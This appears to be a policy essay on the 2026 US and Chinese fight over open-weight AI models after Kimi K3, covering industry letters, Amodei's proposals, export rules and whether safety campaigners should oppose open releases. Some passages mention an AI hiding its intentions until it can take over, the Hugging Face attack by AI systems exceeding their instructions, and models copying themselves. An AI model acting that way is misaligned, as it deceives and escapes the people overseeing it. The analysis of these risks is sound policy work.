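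### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the model made investors doubt how long America's lead in AI would last and raised questions about the billions of dollars going into data centres. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most powerful chips and improperly distilling American models.

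US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones, but there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out.

Besides an outright ban, the government could put Chinese developers on a sanctions list, publish security warnings, or make American companies that host Chinese models legally liable for them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described how vague official warnings could create enough legal risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off", but not so much that the big cloud companies stopped hosting Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts. The New York Times reported that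 the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They wrote about keeping America competitive and, as Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune, did not mention China or Moonshot.

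The signatories argued mainly on economic grounds. They cited lower costs, control over data and the freedom to change suppliers, and said that competition between models spreads to chips, cloud services and applications. They asked the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They described distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying of closed models.

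On safety, they conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

The economic case is strong, and Hugging Face's use of an open model during the July attack supports the point about defenders. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker, because a programmer can read source code and correct mistakes in it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. The letter also discusses attack and defence only in computer security and never mentions biological weapons, where defence is much slower.

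By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Amazon, Google, SpaceX and OpenAI, which TechRadar describes as signing quietly. Anthropic did not sign.

### Amodei's answer

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his statement, which Anthropic published, he wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

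Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build AI more powerful than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its models. The most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. In this version of the centralised-developer scenario, the danger comes from Beijing rather than from an American company.

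He is less worried, though still concerned, about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may pose more of these risks than closed ones. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Instead of a ban he proposed three measures:

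- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

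Testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that broad access favours defenders. He fears it favours attackers in biology, where defences take years to build. He wants tests to settle such questions.

The statement does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails the test. A closed developer could add filters, limit the model to verified customers and test it again, while an open developer could only retrain the model or keep the weights private. If passing were a condition of release, the test would restrict open developers more, and could prevent them from publishing particular models even though open models as a category stayed legal. That may be the right policy for a model that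 helps people start epidemics, but it is also why open developers may not find Amodei's rejection of a ban very reassuring.

### Who would make money?

In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the most to gain from a crackdown. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which big companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out.

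All three of Amodei's measures would suit Anthropic. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects the product it sells, and mandatory tests would add little work for a company that already tests its models. Anthropic had told the Senate in June that Alibaba had carried out the "largest known distillation attack" against it, according to Quartz (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thinks restrictions may favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

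The defenders have business interests too. Nvidia can sell more chips if cheap models make more people use AI. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Many of the software companies that signed the letter would save money by using open models. DoorDash, for example, sends some internal tasks to Kimi, according to its co-founder. SpaceX also signed, and it owns Anysphere, which built a coding model on a version of Kimi, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

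Both sides would profit from their own advice, so claims that go against a company's interest deserve extra weight. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models, which would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Anthropic also supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. On the other side, the companies that signed the letter admitted that nobody can control published weights.

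The New York Times, however, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. This could fit Anthropic's public position if the restrictions were aimed at distillation. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's public position, since the company signed the letter and its spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness".

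### What Washington did next

On 4 August, White House officials told AI companies in a private meeting that a new framework for testing models would leave out open-weight ones. The voluntary framework follows an executive order that President Trump signed in June. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the framework covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. Open models might still have to be tested later if their abilities improved sharply.

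The government therefore exempted such models even from voluntary tests, less than three weeks after Kimi K3 prompted talk of a ban. Bloomberg called this a setback for Amodei. For someone worried about the leading developers, the framework at least focuses on the right companies, but tests just before public release may come too late.

The exemption is harder to defend if the worry is misuse. Testing before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw. It is also feasible, since the American and British governments tested Kimi K3 just before its weights came out. The administration's general dislike of regulation probably explains the exemption better. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Trump was also due to meet Xi Jinping in less than two months.

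Congress considered helping American open models instead of restricting all open models. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the adoption of American open models. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, threats to personal data, weak safeguards and help with weapons of mass destruction, and publish comparisons with American models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The office's summary mentions no restrictions on releases. It mentions weapons risks only for foreign models, although a terrorist can strip the safeguards from an American open model too.

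The government did act on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced computing power abroad. The rule, which took effect three days later, requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know the receiving data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. For comparison, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba.

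The rule does not mention open weights, but it could slow the companies that publish most of the capable open-weight models. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule as the latest attempt to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

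Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the defenders' most prominent spokesman, promoted the July letter in his first post on X. He resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He soon returned to the job. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to listed organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Megaspeed provides computing power and does not develop models. As of October, the department had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

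Officials also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, would be one of them. Moolenaar and another House committee chairman were already investigating such companies. But when Reuters reported the disclosure plan in November, the government had still not restricted or penalized Chinese AI companies. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations ran on a Chinese model, from Alibaba.

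American companies also made distillation harder. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history that its models see, because copiers could use such edits to extract the models' reasoning. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the restrictions on chips and distillation as a serious threat to Chinese developers. Two of Amodei's three requests had therefore advanced by the end of November, but mandatory testing, the one he aimed most directly at misuse, had not.

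### Limits from Beijing

The supply of Chinese open models also depends on the Chinese government. In early July, before Kimi K3 came out, officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi's 17 July speech encouraging open source also called for "security and controllability", and thinks China had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

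A draft followed on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from the ministries of commerce and science, would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely. The draft covers the weights and other core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold.

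The draft would treat open releases favourably. It does not cover technology that is already public, and a company publishing a new model could get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. But a company that lets foreigners use a restricted model only through a website or API would need no licence. The draft would therefore make selling access slightly easier than publishing weights, and officials could later curb open releases by making the licence harder to get.

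The proposal was still a draft on 17 November, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), but companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so.

China's commerce ministry gave reasons familiar to people in AI safety, including the need to keep AI under human control and the risk that terrorists or others could use it against critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on the strongest models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, which Xi has long treated as part of national security.

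### What each camp is afraid of

| Main fear | Who expressed it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| China overtaking the United States | Kratsios, Moolenaar and Amodei | Chip controls and action against distillation |
| A few companies controlling AI | Sacks, Mozilla and other signatories of the letter | Few or no limits on open releases |
| Misuse | Amodei, as a lesser concern, and China's commerce ministry | Tests before release, or export licences |
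| Loss of control | AI safety campaigners, and Amodei in part | Limits on the most powerful systems |
| Lost revenue | Rarely admitted, but relevant to companies on both sides | Rules that favour their own products |

The fears overlap. In July, for example, Chinese officials and American technology companies both praised openness. Lichtenberg (2026) noted that the companies' language was much closer to Beijing's than to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Academic researchers had a different concern. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

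The pressure for restrictions in 2026 came mostly from people responsible for trade, national security or relations with China. They cited stolen technology, hidden security flaws and American dependence on Chinese suppliers. A rule based on those concerns could ban Kimi K3 but allow an equally capable American open model, which would make little sense to someone worried that open models could help cause an epidemic.

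Organised AI safety groups were much less visibly involved. EleutherAI and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, signed the July letter, but none of the main campaign groups did. The day before the letter came out, ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation were backing the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not cover models that people download and run themselves. In the same month, the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for ways to slow AI development and did not mention published weights.

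Some people in AI safety still want to restrict powerful open models, and groups may have lobbied for this in private. The movement helped put the idea on the agenda in 2023 with proposals that would have stopped some open releases. But the officials who took up restrictions in 2026 had their own reasons, and were already drafting restrictions a year before Kimi K3.

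## Should safety campaigners spend political effort against open models?

The main AI safety campaign groups stayed out of the fight over open weights in the summer of 2026. Scott Alexander defended that choice in August in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he reports that most AI safety organisations have been quietly neutral and that he knows of none that makes open models central to its campaigning. His reasons concern political capital, the limited goodwill and attention a movement can use to get laws passed.

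### Alexander's case for waiting

In Alexander's view, people and their governments hate paying to prepare for a threat but are eager to act once it has hurt someone, as they showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face attack. Campaigning for prevention therefore takes a lot of political effort and earns little thanks, and he thinks a movement should do it only when the first warning shot would come too late.

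A takeover by a superintelligent AI passes this test. The AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, as the Japanese navy did before Pearl Harbor, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Criminal hacking fails the test. Alexander expects billions of dollars of damage and some lawsuits, then a panic in which governments ban open-weight AI, long before hackers take down the internet. He expects much the same with biological weapons. AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so someone mailing anthrax might kill two people instead of one, and he thinks the government would then ban everything.

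He also thinks campaigners would lose. In his view, fighting the coalition behind the July letter before any disaster would use up all the movement's political capital. He thinks they should say honestly what they expect to happen, take no action, and save their effort for dangers nobody else will deal with. They could still support a good law that happened to hurt open models, if they admitted that it would. He adds that open models might let people own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms, so the models' defenders deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

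### Would the warning come in time?

Governments often respond to disasters with less than a ban. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens but did not stop the research. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within two weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but the bill has not become law. Two deaths might well produce hearings and new bills instead of the sweeping ban that Alexander predicts.

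An incident also serves as a warning only if people recognise it as one. In November Zvi reported that hackers had stolen billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and he did not attribute the theft to AI. If criminals used an open model for such a theft, they would run it on their own machines, so no company would have a record of their requests and investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

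A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but would not recall the model the attacker used. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models published before the ban cannot cause much more harm than the first attack did. Alexander's argument requires models to improve fairly little between the first attack and the ban.

He raises the best objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attempts between the time AI makes them twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first attack with an open model could then kill millions.

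The chance of a warning before AI makes attacks far more effective depends on how fast AI improves and how often investigators recognise an attempt as AI-assisted. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI assistance makes attacks twice as effective now and that this multiple doubles every four months. It would reach a thousandfold after nine more doublings, or three years. If investigators recognise an average of one AI-assisted attempt a year, and the attempts are independent, the chance of three years without a warning is e^−3, or about 5%. If progress were twice as fast, the chance of reaching a thousandfold without a warning would be 22%, and if it were ten times as fast, 74%. At the original pace, but with an average of one recognised attempt every five years, the chance would be 55%.

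Alexander has two replies. He expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and he thinks hacking alone will get people's attention first. Both are plausible, but the first is a guess about a handful of unusual people. The second assumes that a government frightened by hacking would restrict dangerous models in general, when it might only test them for hacking, the ability the White House's voluntary framework covers.

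He also finds the historical record reassuring. The median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person. But the median is a poor measure of a danger that consists mostly of rare, enormous events. In 2025 an AI safety researcher estimated that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of that figure came from a chance of somewhat above 0.1% a year of another pandemic like Covid.

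The same researcher still concluded that people who mainly fear an AI takeover should not campaign against such releases, because open models help outsiders do alignment research and show the public what AI can do. The researcher put the chance of a takeover at about 30%, so even reducing it modestly could save more people than the releases would kill. This is a harsher argument for neutrality than Alexander's, because it accepts the deaths instead of expecting governments to prevent them. The researcher did not recommend publishing the models either, and said it would be a "unilateral and aggressive" act for a company to release one above that level.

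But the researcher thought open weights would probably become harmful once a model could speed up progress in AI methods by about 50%, or could survive and copy itself without help. If METR's tentative reading of its data is right, Anthropic's internal models may already meet the first condition. Open models could meet it within a year or so, though most of their users would lack the computing power to take advantage of it.

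The part of Alexander's argument about takeover is sound, but he oversimplifies it. The Hugging Face attack was an early sign of the danger from AI systems that exceed their instructions. But such signs come from systems too weak or too careless to avoid detection, and a more capable one might give no further sign. A seizure of power by insiders fits his test at least as well, since a successful coup could leave nobody able to respond.

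Some forecasts also leave little time. *AI #194*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, reports that many people shortened their forecasts after METR published its report on Anthropic in November. Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Zvi thinks the changes have gone too far. If the shorter forecasts are right, a warning is less likely, which weakens Alexander's reassurance about biology. Campaigners would also have a year or less to get rules for the leading developers, so his advice about where to spend effort becomes stronger.

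His case for waiting is therefore good for hacking and weaker for biology. But campaigners worried about biology can work on measures that do not involve open models. For example, they could push for rules requiring companies that make DNA to order to check more carefully what their customers are buying. Few people in the open-weights coalition would have a reason to object.

### Reasons to act before a disaster

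The best argument for opposing open models now is that a government that wrongly blocks a release can allow it later, but a released model cannot be recalled. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed.

Waiting could also make a later restriction harder to pass, because more businesses come to depend on open models. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, according to the Manhattan Institute. By mid-2026, Chinese models of all kinds handled about 61%, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, but large companies are moving in the same direction. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper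 AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

These companies would lobby against losing access. That is also a problem for Alexander's argument, which assumes that governments would impose a ban quickly after the first deaths. A ban on new releases would be easier to pass than a ban on use, because companies like Revolut could keep the models they already have.

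Exempting open models from regulation encourages more releases and gives more people a reason to defend the exemption. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. The department exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that countries facing limits under the rule could escape the controls on a model trained with American chips by publishing its weights. But the department moved to scrap the rule in May 2025, so nobody found out how hard the exemption would have been to repeal.

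Some campaigners also want to prepare for the political opportunity a disaster would create. In an early online debate about open models, one participant argued that the movement would waste that opportunity unless it prepared beforehand. Legislators in a hurry tend to take up whatever bill is ready. But writing a bill, publishing a prediction and briefing a few officials take far less effort than a public campaign, and Alexander's advice allows most of that.

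These arguments support a narrow rule for models that could help people cause mass deaths. They are much weaker grounds for opposing open models in general, since most of those in use today are far less dangerous.

### Allies against the largest laboratories?

Many open-source advocates and safety campaigners distrust the same companies. danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, wants governments to stop frontier development because the companies doing it "will not self-regulate". Elizabeth Seger led the 2023 paper that recommended keeping some highly capable models closed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, she now says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power.

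Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, shares this distrust. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many people's views on AI safety are genuine, but that the big laboratories also have cheaper rivals to worry about. Signatories of the letter hosted by Microsoft complain, as safety campaigners do, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

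Safety campaigners and supporters of open models could jointly ask for outside access to unreleased models, reports on how companies use them internally, and protection for employees who speak out. None of this would burden someone who fine-tunes a small model. In return, campaigners could agree not to oppose most open-weight releases.

Some defenders of open weights would not join the alliance. Nvidia, OpenAI and Google all signed the letter, but OpenAI and Google are among the largest laboratories, and Nvidia sells chips to the largest laboratories. Libertarians are also doubtful partners. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects to government restrictions on how the industry develops, an objection that would presumably extend to a halt at OpenAI. Academic researchers, small companies and critics of monopoly are more likely partners. One safety advocate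 remarked in the early debate that they had never seen an open-source advocate support any restriction on closed developers other than making them publish. danielms has since provided a counterexample, but a coalition would need more than one such person.

### How the two sides fell out

In 2023 a policy paper argued for banning powerful open models, partly because of the risk of biological weapons. The essay *Propaganda or Science* checked every source it cited on this risk and found no good evidence. Apart from statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data, the evidence came from one experiment, which had no control group and so could not show whether people did better with a model than they would have with a search engine.

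One researcher whose study drew this criticism later agreed that a control group using search engines would have made the work much more rigorous. The Boston trial of 2025 had a control group and found no clear benefit from the models of the time. The critics were therefore right about the method, though nobody had shown that the danger was imaginary. One critic wrote that biological risk looked like a means to the goal of banning open models. This was unfair to people who really feared an epidemic, but weak evidence made the suspicion easy to believe.

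A second quarrel began with a 2023 paper that proposed licensing frontier AI. Jeremy Howard's essay on "dislightenment" started as a critical review of it. In a later online discussion about the politics of AI safety, one participant said that campaigners had caused "completely unnecessary" polarisation by failing to appreciate open-source advocates' fear of concentrated power. One of the paper's lead authors disagreed, saying that page 31 acknowledged each of Howard's main points and that several of his co-authors had written about concentrated power elsewhere. He thought Howard found the idea of licensing itself outrageous, and that more politeness would not have changed that. The lead author also thought that researchers who tried to avoid making any enemies would end up misrepresenting what they believed.

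The other participant replied that a mention on page 31 was not enough for someone who considered concentrated power the main issue. How angry people became and whether campaigners could have won other allies still depended on what campaigners did. The lead author accepted that the paper should have said more about centralisation.

He was probably right that nothing would have won Howard over. But a bill's fate depends more on people without a settled view, such as start-up founders and academics. How campaigners treat their strongest critics influences these people too. SB 1047 lost the support of some of them because of fears about modified copies, and later amendments only partly addressed those fears.

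By 2026, even a demand for equal treatment could provoke the same anger, as happened when Anthropic asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) said the company was advocating what amounts to a ban, and *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Both have a point about models that would fail the tests, but they go too far in treating the tests as a ban on models that would pass.

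Staying neutral does not fully protect campaigners from the anger of people who support open weights. Alexander notes that some of these supporters suspect the AI safety movement of organising the opposition, even though most safety groups have kept quiet. Campaigners who want to be believed may have to say publicly which releases they would accept.

### When would opposition be worth the cost?

A simple calculation can show how these judgements fit together. Let p_D be the share of catastrophic risk that comes from diffuse access, and p_C the share that comes from the leading developers. A campaign against open models succeeds with probability s, and its rules then remove a fraction r_D of the diffuse-access risk. The campaign also lowers the chance of passing rules for the leading developers by d, and those rules would have removed a fraction r_C of the risk there. Opposition is worth it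 if

p_D × s × r_D > p_C × d × r_C

Nobody has measured these inputs, so the values here are invented. Suppose that s is 0.2, r_D is 0.25, d is 0.05 and r_C is 0.3. The campaign then removes on average 5% of the diffuse-access risk and gives up a 1.5% reduction in the other risk. If the two shares add up to 1, campaigning against open models is worthwhile only when p_D, the share of the risk that comes from diffuse access, is above 0.015 / (0.05 + 0.015), or about 23%.

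Doubling d to 0.10 raises the break-even share to about 38%. Such a doubling could easily happen if campaigners also gave up an alliance with open-source advocates. If that alliance would have made rules for the leading developers 5 percentage points more likely, d includes those 5 points as well as the direct damage.

| Change to the starting values | Break-even share of diffuse-access risk |
|---|---|
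| None | 23% |
| d doubles to 0.10 | 38% |
| s halves to 0.10 | 38% |
| Both of these | 55% |
| r_D falls to 0.05 | 60% |

The last row could describe an American law that did not bind Chinese developers, who publish most of the capable open models. If Alexander is right that a campaign would fail, s is close to zero and opposition is almost never worth it. But d might be close to zero if campaigners could oppose open models through a separate bill that their opponents did not connect with the first. It could be negative if legislators trusted the campaigners more because their warnings came true. Opposition would then be worth it at almost any value of p_D.

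The formula leaves out any help that open models give in reducing the risk from the leading developers. If successful restrictions also stopped outside research that would have removed 5% of that risk, the break-even share would rise from 23% to 33%, with the other starting values unchanged.

People can also disagree about p_D because they are counting different harms. Someone counting expected deaths over the next five years will give more weight to a terrible epidemic than someone counting only human extinction, and may reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

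### Rules between a ban and doing nothing

Richard Ngo would ideally keep open models a year or two behind the frontier, to give the world time to assess and prepare for new dangers. He thought they were already that far behind when he wrote this, but the lag is now four to eight months, so somebody would have to enforce a longer one. If open models caught up, he would support a compulsory waiting period in which a developer offered its model to defenders, perhaps through an API, before publishing the weights. He wants its length fixed so that officials and lobbyists cannot drag it out.

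Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short, voluntary version of this. A delay of a few months would give software companies time to fix flaws but would do little against a new disease. A year's delay would remove much of an open model's commercial value, and its developers might fight it almost as hard as a ban.

Making release depend on testing suits biological risks better, because a dangerous model could stay private for as long as the danger lasted. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has published a plan that begins with monitored API access and moves towards full release as the evidence supports it, SmarterX reports. Because the plan is voluntary, it has the weakness that Özcan and colleagues describe, that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Tech Policy Press has published an argument for making risk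 assessments compulsory whether or not a company plans to release the weights.

Of these options, compulsory testing would do the most for someone who fears both scenarios, if it applied before a company used a model internally. It is also the option Iaso and Masnick attacked, and American courts might object to it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. A narrow test with a published standard would probably be easier to defend, both in court and to open-source advocates, than broad official discretion.

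The Manhattan Institute instead proposes trading antitrust protection for open-weight models. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. Those that accepted the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the laboratories' own business, which leaves only a narrow range of suitable models.

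This would please open-source advocates and could replace some Chinese models with better-tested American ones. It would not stop Chinese releases or limit what a laboratory did with its best model in private. The proposal is about cooperation on safety and security threats, but campaigners who want laboratories to coordinate a slowdown might gain something if the protection covered that too.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest requiring large laboratories to publish small "analog" models, distilled from their biggest models and trained in a similar way. Outsiders could study these as stand-ins for the closed models. This would be a smaller obligation and would serve safety research more directly. One participant in the 2025 discussion of open releases found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open models, and saw them working mostly with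 versions of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If that is typical, small models could provide much of the research benefit with less danger of misuse. It is uncertain whether a small model shares the faults of a large one, and laboratories that fear distillation would probably object to publishing distilled copies.

Khawam recommends export controls aimed at chokepoints, which avoid the question of publication. American Action Forum describes four bills in Congress meant to close gaps in the controls, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, but warns of smuggling and uneven enforcement by allies. Just Security is more pessimistic, arguing that controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once new ideas spread around the world through open releases and the people who adapt them.

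Chip controls have more support in Washington than any rule on publishing weights, so campaigning for them would take less political effort. The controls do nothing about American laboratories, and they could make it harder to reach the agreement with China that an international halt would need. But inspectors could not enforce a limit on frontier training without knowing where the chips are. If campaigners helped to build a system for tracking chips, inspectors could later use it to check on OpenAI and Anthropic.
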